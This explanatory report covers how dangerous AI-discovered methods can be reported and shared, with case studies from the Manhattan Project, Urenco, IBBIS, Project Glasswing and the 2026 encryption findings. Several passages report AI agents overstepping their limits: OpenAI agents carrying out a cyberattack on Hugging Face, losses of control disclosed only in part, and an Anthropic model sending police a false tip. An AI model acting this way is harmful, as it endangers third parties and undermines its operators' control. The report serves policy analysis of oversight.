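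Even a binding version would not cover the finder's method. The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls, and they also provide for reports of near-misses. A model that learns to attack water utilities because an engineer trained it to has taken no uninstructed action. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is building a separate reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks "and other issues". The last category could be made to include discoveries, but nobody has yet defined it.

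Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI wants a statute requiring incident reporting and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. These duties would apply only when a model misbehaves, so they would not cover a dangerous method that worked as its inventor intended.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

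*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an October 2026 framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The disclosures are meant to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), had already called for binding federal safety standards. It argued that there is no transparency if only the leading laboratories can tell whether the standards still measure the most advanced systems.

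Such a duty could warn officials that AI was speeding up its own development before anything went wrong. It would also bring them close to a developer's most valuable secrets. Officials can learn a lot from measuring what share of experiments AI agents design and run, or how much time the agents save. If they also collect the techniques that make the agents effective, someone who stole the files could use those techniques to catch up with the leading developers. ARI's proposal would be much safer if officials collected the measurements rather than the techniques.

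A compulsory report on AI's role in research would cover the finder's method only by accident. An engineer made the discovery, so the report might leave it out. If an AI agent had made the same discovery while working on the company's next model, the report might have to include it.

### What to put in a report, and who should read it

The finder could first send the government a notice that describes what the method does, which utilities are at risk and how they can defend themselves. The finder would keep the detailed instructions on its own premises and let a few officials watch a demonstration there. Anyone who stole the notice would learn that the method exists, which is harmful in itself, but not how to carry it out.

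If companies report only summaries of their findings, a central office may not be able to tell when two of them have found the same thing, as it could with the full methods. Such a match is the best available sign that a secret is about to get out. The companies could allow for this by letting an official compare their methods in person when the summaries look alike.

The chance of containment depends heavily on how many people read the report. Under the earlier formula, a method with 20 holders and one expected rediscovery every four years has a 70% chance of staying contained for a year. Reporting it to a single office where ten people read it lowers this to 67%. Reporting it instead to 28 bodies, equivalent to ENISA plus one response team per EU country, with five readers at each, would lower it to 35%. These figures assume that readers leak independently. If the single office also had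 a 10% chance of a break-in during the year, its figure would fall to about 60%, still well above the 35% for 28 bodies.

Reports often travel beyond the office that first receives them. California's emergency office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security, but it doesn't need the company's permission. Euratom's rules are stricter. The originating state must consent before a security-graded application reaches a company, and the Community must pay compensation for leaks. The AI laws don't promise compensation, though doing so would give officials a good reason to collect less information.

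An authority may also want to use what it learns. The June executive order created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, and gave a role in it to the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computers. The order does not limit what the agency may do with a flaw before the fix is released. It does require suitable limits on use and disclosure when developers let the government test an unreleased model. However, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised the testing framework in August without releasing it, so outsiders could not check whether the limits were strict.

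US agencies have a procedure for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. That procedure would suit the finder's method poorly, because no manufacturer could repair the method. A separate rule could forbid officials to use a reported method except for defence, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether an intelligence agency was obeying it. California avoids part of the problem by sending reports to an emergency office, which has no hackers of its own and so has less reason than the NSA to misuse a secret. However, such an office also has less experience guarding secrets.

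### Reports that a court might read

Companies worry about lawsuits as well as theft. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record exactly what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which helps people trying to prevent a repeat but also people preparing a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

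If that is right, the public heard about a third of what investigators heard. Other developers could conclude that a frank answer to the authorities will end up in a legal complaint. The case rests on consumer protection and public nuisance law, so it does not depend on any duty to report incidents. One way to address this is to follow a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which keeps the reports it requires out of court and exempts them from public records requests, but leaves investigators free to establish the same facts by other means. Similar protection would make it safer for the finder to describe its method honestly, though it would somewhat disadvantage people harmed by a company that had reported and then done nothing.

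Protecting the reports would not help with incidents that a company hasn't noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's position that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't detect this until late September. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would not have shortened that two-month delay.

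Under national reporting laws, the invented consortium's duty to share could also spread a dangerous method to more governments. Suppose the United States, the EU and China each required their own companies to report any dangerous method they learned of, including one that came from a partner. If an American company found such a method and told only the US government, one government would hold it. If the company then sent the method to its eight European and American partners and its two Chinese partners, each would have to file its own report. Within days, several governments could hold the method, including at least one that the US government regards as an adversary.

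## Can partners share on a need-to-know basis, and how well has it worked?

The charter required the American company in the last example to send its whole method to every partner. A consortium could instead share on a need-to-know basis, giving each person only what their task requires. Partnerships have tried this with atomic bombs, uranium enrichment, protein designs and, since April 2026, an AI model that finds software flaws. Some secrets leaked through people who needed them for their work, and some people who needed a warning did not get one.

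### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted workers to know only what their jobs required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, tens of thousands of people enriched uranium under this rule. The young women who ran one plant's control panels knew to keep needles within set limits, but not what the machines were separating. This did little harm to their work, since the task was routine and the instructions were clear. Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the site, recalled that they outproduced a team of scientists in a contest because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

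Need-to-know sharing did more harm in research. At the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, technicians ran long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. The physicist Richard Feynman said in a 1975 lecture that they had finished three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. Some of this improvement came from a better way of running several problems at once, but Feynman said the technicians had invented some of the new methods themselves.

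Oppenheimer had also refused to divide his scientists into compartments. Those with a white badge could discuss any part of the work and attend a weekly colloquium about it. Groves disliked this but accepted it, and isolated the whole laboratory instead. Censors read the mail, and scientists needed permission to exchange information with the project's other sites.

Stricter compartments would not have prevented most of the damage from Klaus Fuchs's espionage, which is the obvious argument against the colloquium. Fuchs worked on the bomb design that the Soviet Union later copied, so he needed to know the details he gave away. Compartments might have kept him from learning how fast the United States was producing plutonium and enriched uranium, which he also reported. Compartments did limit what another spy, the machinist David Greenglass, could betray. He made moulds for the bomb's explosive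 charges and could offer only crude sketches.

Poor vetting did more harm than the colloquium. Fuchs came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a group of British scientists. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had investigated them, although British security had old reports of Fuchs's communist links. A consortium that relies on each member to vet its own staff takes the same risk.

Secrecy at Oak Ridge put workers in danger. Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to inspect the plants, where he found workers storing enriched uranium in solution who did not know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. According to Feynman, army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that much less can start a chain reaction when the uranium is dissolved in water. The radiation could have killed people nearby,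 although there would have been no nuclear explosion. An accident of this kind at Oak Ridge in 1958 irradiated eight workers.

Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger. If the army objected, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for safety at the plant unless the plant's staff were fully informed. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes. The staff needed to know how to store uranium and why it mattered, but they didn't need the bomb's design.

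Inspectors need broad access to spot such dangers, which makes them a security risk too. George Koval, a spy for Soviet military intelligence, could enter many buildings at Oak Ridge because he monitored radiation there.

### How Urenco lost its centrifuge designs

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to pool their work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. They formed a joint company, Urenco. A committee of the three governments supervises it and must decide unanimously, so each government can veto a transfer of the technology.

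In 1972 FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked as a subcontractor on the project, hired a Pakistani metallurgist called Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had clearance only for less sensitive work. In 1974 the Dutch partner needed someone to translate classified German centrifuge designs. Khan had studied in both countries and knew both languages, so he got the job and spent 16 days with the documents in a restricted part of the Almelo plant. The partnership had brought German secrets to the Netherlands, and the translation gave Khan a legitimate reason to read them. Need-to-know failed because his employer assigned him the task without checking that his clearance covered it.

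Khan's colleague Frits Veerman saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and told his superiors, who did little. Their employer, the subcontractor FDO, moved Khan away from centrifuge work in October 1975, after he had aroused suspicion elsewhere. He left for Pakistan that December with design information and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan used both to build an enrichment plant, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

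### Enrichment plants as black boxes

Later partners have received Urenco's centrifuges without learning how to make them. Enrichment Technology Company builds the centrifuges and installs them in "black box" plants. The plants' operators put uranium in and take enriched uranium out, but may not examine the machines. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, works on these terms. So does a plant in the south of France, even though a French company owns half of Enrichment Technology Company.

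This is practical because a modern centrifuge can spin for many years without maintenance, so the operator has little reason to open it. Enriched uranium also reveals almost nothing about the machine that produced it. But the operator has to rely on its supplier for replacements and for explanations when something goes wrong.

A black box can make outsiders suspicious, because the same machines could produce uranium for weapons. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge plants agreed on a compromise with international inspectors. The inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year, to look for signs of forbidden enrichment, but they do not see inside the machines.

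There is no publicly known theft of centrifuge designs from one of these plants. But a black box cannot stop a customer from developing its own centrifuge. Russia supplied centrifuge plants to China from the 1990s, reportedly on similar terms, and China later built plants with Chinese centrifuges. It is not publicly known whether access to the Russian centrifuges helped.

### Vetted access to withheld data

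Scientific data are harder to share on a need-to-know basis, because a scientist who wants to check a result usually needs the details. The 2012 US policy provided no custodian for details redacted from work such as the bird flu studies, but a protein design project has since created one.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Microsoft researchers and the biochemist David Baker used AI to produce altered versions of the toxin ricin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, and that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised the team not to distribute its early paper.

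The researchers first told those who could repair the screening software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by its chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, describes ten months of confidential work with partners to study the weakness and develop patches. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the original software failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, while each patched version missed only a few percent. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) made the work public in *Science* that October, after the patches were widely in use.

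The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the paper's most sensitive material. If a screening company in Singapore wanted to test its software on the altered sequences, it would tell IBBIS who it is, where its scientists work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts would then decide whether the research is legitimate and relevant. If the committee approved, the company would sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms and receive the data.

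IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. The Singapore company could probably run its tests with the sequences alone, without the software that generates more of them.

IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. If nobody had the money to answer requests or review the risk, a restriction meant to be temporary could become permanent.

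It is hard to tell how well the scheme works. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long it takes to decide. No leak is publicly known, but that would be unsurprising if only a few people had the data.

The danger may also be smaller than the first tests suggested. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found that current tools cannot reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stays active and evades screening. If the tools improve, the withheld sequences could become both easier for others to reproduce and more useful to an attacker. The committee would then have to decide whether keeping them secret was still useful.

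Once an approved user has downloaded the data, IBBIS can rely only on the agreement. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers for AI tools as well and points out that managed access allows oversight of how people use them. A custodian that runs a tool on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut a user off.

### Project Glasswing and the right to warn others

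Anthropic kept this kind of control over Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April 2026. Under Project Glasswing, eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used the model to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. They could send the model tasks but did not receive its weights.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), set out much lighter commitments for the partners than the invented charter does for its members. The partners would share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned and could safely disclose.

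Partners also signed agreements with confidentiality terms. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, complained to Anthropic that the terms prevented partners from warning others about critical flaws. He wrote that a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller organisations that rely on similar software. In his letter, which appears in the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he asked OpenAI to give its users the same freedom.

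Anthropic disputed part of this. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA". Partners had asked for confidentiality themselves, partly because they feared attackers would target them. The agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much they forbade.

In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code from the project at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. They could share with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source developers and even the public. The change had some immediate effect. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* notes that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published an account of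 its work with the model the day the news came out and invited other teams to compare notes.

The confidentiality terms had treated flaws in a company's own systems the same as flaws in software that others also use. A company has good reason to hide flaws in its own systems until it has repaired them, but a flaw in shared software endangers the other users too. Suppose a large utility finds a flaw in a control program that 200 smaller utilities also run. If it tells only the program's maker, the others remain exposed until a repair is ready. If it explains the flaw to all 200, any of them could leak it. It could instead advise them to disconnect the program from the internet for now, which reveals only that the program has a weakness. The May terms allow any of these choices but do not require the utility to warn anyone.

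### Findings that nobody had time to fix

Many of the people who had to fix the flaws were outside the project. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May says the company had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

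Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings. This comparison is harsh because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone, and the count appears to leave out flaws that partners repaired in their own products. But maintainers had fixed only about 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings that they had received and that Anthropic had not withdrawn.

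Secrecy also makes the results hard to check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic argues in its defence that publishing details before users have installed a patch would endanger them. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* raises the broader concern that one company finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the model. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that it might eventually be better for an independent body to run the work.

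### A way in through a contractor

A few people in a private online chat gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located from an earlier leak about the company's practices. They reportedly kept using it, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

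The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The earlier survival model gives his claim some support. If 2,000 people had access and each leaked on average once in 200 years, there would be a 57% chance of a leak within a month. However, the reported intruders did not get in through any of those companies, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept them out, though tighter control of contractors might have.

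Anthropic was in a better position than Urenco was after Khan left. The intruders could use the model, but there is no sign that they obtained its weights or learned how to train it. A company can block unauthorised users once it finds them, although it cannot take back what they have learned.

The group then grew quickly. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. Anthropic was therefore under pressure to admit more members, even though doing so carried risks.

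### Daybreak and the move towards outputs

On 11 May, OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, which was easier to benefit from. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that any company could ask OpenAI to scan its software for flaws. Direct access was still tiered. Anyone could use the standard GPT-5.5 model, verified defenders could use it with fewer restrictions, and a smaller group could use a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI was wary of exercising too much central control over which industries took part.

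A company that asks for a scan can learn about its own flaws without using the model. In June OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) extended this arrangement to security firms, which could build the model into their products while their customers had no direct access to it. For managed services, OpenAI says the firm's trained staff operate the model and "customers receive the outcome", which is close to the division of labour at a black-box enrichment plant.

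Daybreak also tried to reduce the maintainers' workload. Under its Patch the Planet initiative, paid researchers check the flaws, remove duplicates and help write repairs before they contact a project. OpenAI says a first five-day effort found hundreds of possible flaws and completed dozens of patches. It also reports that its wider scanning service has led to more than 500,000 fixes, but software counted those automatically, so the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's much smaller number of confirmed repairs.

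Anthropic adopted a similar approach in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Business customers can now have Mythos 5 scan their own code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot use the scan to ask for a working attack. These limited outputs probably also give a rival less material for copying the model than open conversation would.

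Since October, professionals who do need direct access have applied for one of the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | What it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
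| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because the US government helps to review each case |

These tiers follow the need-to-know principle quite closely. A company that runs a power grid does not qualify for Specialized Access on that basis alone, because it can do most of its defensive work in the lowest tier. An organisation with too many users in the upper tiers can lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic normally requires users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw their access. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier.

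The tiers are too new to have a track record. Their user limits apply to each organisation, so the total number of users depends on how many organisations Anthropic admits. A hundred organisations with 25 users each would give 2,500 people the most dangerous form of access.

### What makes need-to-know workable

Sharing is safest when partners can use a result without learning the method. In the invented case, the finder could run its altered model against a utility's systems and send back a list of repairs. That would give the utility most of what it needed, but the other nine laboratories might want the training recipe to check the finder's claim or protect their own models. The finder could test their models instead, but they would have to trust its results, as the operator of a black-box plant has to trust its supplier.

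If some partners do need the method, the group that knows it should be stable as well as small. If 20 people know a secret at any one time, but five leave and are replaced each year, then after four years 40 people know it, and the 20 who have left may now work for competitors. The number of holders in the survival model should include everyone who has ever learned the secret, even contractors, who are easy to leave off a list of partners.

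Warnings need a separate route because the people in danger are often the least likely to be cleared for the secret. Neither the workers at Oak Ridge nor a small utility with flawed software would have passed a need-to-know test for the full details. They needed instructions from someone who understood the hazard and had permission to tell them. A partner's staff also need somewhere other than their employer to report a suspected leak. Veerman reported his suspicions to his employer, which had hired Khan and had reason to avoid a scandal, and he later lost his job.

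## What did AI companies and the US government do about the encryption weaknesses found in 2026?

In December 2026 the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. They urged organisations to replace it sooner, but did not reveal which encryption was affected or how the weaknesses worked. They were trying, on a much larger scale, what had worked at Oak Ridge, where workers could follow instructions for storing uranium without knowing the secret behind them. Anthropic had published two other sets of findings about encryption that year, neither of which threatened systems in use.

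### Two sets of findings that Anthropic published

In July Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found mostly on its own. The first weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a website or message is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, for "post-quantum" schemes, which should withstand future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to halve its effective key length. The second made an existing kind of attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster, though still completely impractical.

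Nobody had to change any software, because no product used HAWK and the real AES is stronger than the simplified version. Anthropic still told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of the papers, and alerted NIST's public mailing list when it released them. This was standard coordinated disclosure, since HAWK's designers were the people who could repair or withdraw the scheme.

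Publication also let others check the work. The model found the AES result in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. Neither researcher was an expert in cryptography, so a rival with a similar model might not need rare specialists either, which makes independent rediscovery more likely.

The second set of findings concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's new post-quantum standards. Anthropic sent its results to several outside cryptographers in the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November and published them on 30 November. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group launched amid online speculation about AI breakthroughs. According to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026),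 its 21 members advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects.

With two weeks' notice, CIRG could publish its own assessment on the same day as Anthropic's results, so readers had the company's claim, the evidence and an independent opinion at once. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the current standards, and those attacks were already far from practical. CIRG recommended continuing the move to those standards, though it expected others to improve the new attack soon. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic acknowledged the results had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use.

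### The findings that the companies withheld

The third set came from tests of unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

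*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected. The NSA both protects US secrets and breaks foreign codes.

Reuters' sources said the pauses in research began in the autumn. In the version The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, one source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI had also paused, and all three companies did so at the NSA's request.

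On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office publicly warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster move the same day.

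The companies then set themselves a much faster timetable than the government had set its agencies. An executive order in June had given agencies until 2035 to finish replacing their encryption. On their most important systems, agencies had to replace the encryption that protects keys by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, with critical systems finishing earlier.

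| | HAWK and simplified AES | Lattices | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on encryption in use | None | No practical effect | Weakens some of it, with no immediate and widespread threat |
| Who learned of it first | HAWK's authors, the US government and industry partners | Several outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| What the public received | Full papers | The mathematical results and an outside assessment | A warning and advice to migrate |
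| Can outsiders check it? | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody can patch the mathematics behind the withheld findings the way HAWK's designers or the makers of a faulty program can patch their own work. Every organisation that uses the affected encryption has to replace it, and some equipment may need new hardware. The people who can make the repair include much of the public, so the companies could not give all of them the details without publishing.

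In July, Anthropic had asked how researchers should respond if a model broke encryption that people relied on, and thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. Outside academics seem to have had little visible part in the eventual decision. Soghoian, an independent security expert, observed in his post *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that academic cryptographers had mostly kept silent about the private findings. He understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

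### How serious is the threat?

Public and private accounts differ in tone. The joint statement says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that this "spooked" the NSA. It is unclear whether the companies would use that computing power to run a known attack or to look for a better one.

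People with experience in the field also disagreed. Soghoian quotes Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, as calling the change a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the government or companies had briefed his firm and that the matter was serious. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new methods quickly.

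These views can be reconciled. Suppose an attack would cost $1 billion of computing today, so no criminal would attempt it. If better methods and cheaper computers cut that cost to a tenth each year, the attack would cost $1 million after three years, before the government's 2030 deadline. The threat would not be immediate, but organisations would need to start work now.

Some information is at risk even before an attack becomes practical. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A company that replaces its encryption in 2027 will protect its new messages but not the ones that adversaries recorded in 2026. If a recorded message must stay private for ten years, containment would have to last that long.

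### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

Several news organisations reported the request, but they relied on unnamed sources and gave different accounts. According to *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from this work, and the New York Times then linked the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA. Axios and Reuters followed on 6 December.

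The New York Times reported that the NSA made the request "in recent weeks", according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. This is hard to reconcile with a pause at Anthropic since October, unless the company stopped before the NSA asked or there was more than one request. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dates an order to halt to the week of the public warning, but also reports that Anthropic stopped in October. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, while Reuters' sources said all three had.

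On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement doesn't mention a pause either. On balance, the reporting suggests that some research did stop and that the NSA was involved, but it is unclear whether the agency ordered this, requested it or only expressed a strong preference. The difference may have been small for a company that depends on the government's goodwill. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime".

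### The rules the NSA is considering

Reuters' sources described three proposals, which the NSA has already shared with AI companies.

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking.
- Companies would limit how far their commercial users could search for weaknesses in encryption.

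Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The secrecy laws on patent applications and nuclear information would be hard to apply to this research. The government could perhaps send another export letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but that would control who receives the research, not whether a company may do it. A formal ban could also face the free-speech objections raised against the encryption controls of the 1990s.

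Security clearances would probably have the most drastic effect. The US normally grants them only to citizens, and the three companies employ researchers from many countries. Wheatley reports that experts worry foreign staff could be unable to continue their own work. The New York Times account suggests a narrower version, in which a small team at each company coordinates closely with the NSA. Fewer people would then hold the knowledge, but a company might have nobody outside the team who knew enough to challenge the team's conclusions.

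The first-look rule would require a company to tell an authority about a discovery as soon as it was made, whether or not the company planned to publish it. Like the invented consortium's charter, the rule would depend on judging which discoveries are "significant", which is hard because many advances in cryptography look minor until somebody combines them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to apply the third proposal by strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used encryption. These safeguards also affect people testing their own products, and they do nothing about open-weight models.

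### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA has asked for early access to research in the past. In the late 1970s it worried that academic papers on cryptography would help foreign governments. At its request, the American Council on Education convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes and would explain its reasons, and an advisory committee could consider disagreements. Authors and publishers would be free to ignore the agency's advice. George Davida, a member of the group whose cipher device had briefly been under a secrecy order in 1978, dissented.

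Voluntary review could prevent an author from revealing something sensitive by accident, but it could not stop publication by an author who disagreed with the agency or by anyone else with a copy. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods. Somebody passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The 1981 scheme was milder than the 2026 proposals. It applied to finished papers, whereas the reported pauses stopped research before it could produce a result. The study group also published its terms and proposed a body to hear disputes, while the NSA has circulated its current proposals privately. But the NSA now has fewer people to persuade. In 1981 it needed the cooperation of academics at many universities, whereas in 2026 three companies seem to have done most of the work that worried it. The NSA will lose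 this advantage once more laboratories have models of similar ability.

### Who should decide?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 6 December that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. An AI company cannot easily judge what a weakness would mean for military systems or foreign intelligence services, and it may have commercial reasons to announce a breakthrough early or play it down. VandeHei thinks the government acted sensibly and argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff for the job.

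Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause limits what China could steal, and requiring security clearances would reduce the number of people it could recruit or deceive. Clearances would help less against a break-in at the company, and they are far from reliable against spies, since Fuchs had passed a government's vetting.

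The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts part of the government's case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports responsible disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but distinguishes caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing down discovery itself. She doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on the company's interests. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in their joint statement, even though both had reportedly paused the research she wants to continue.

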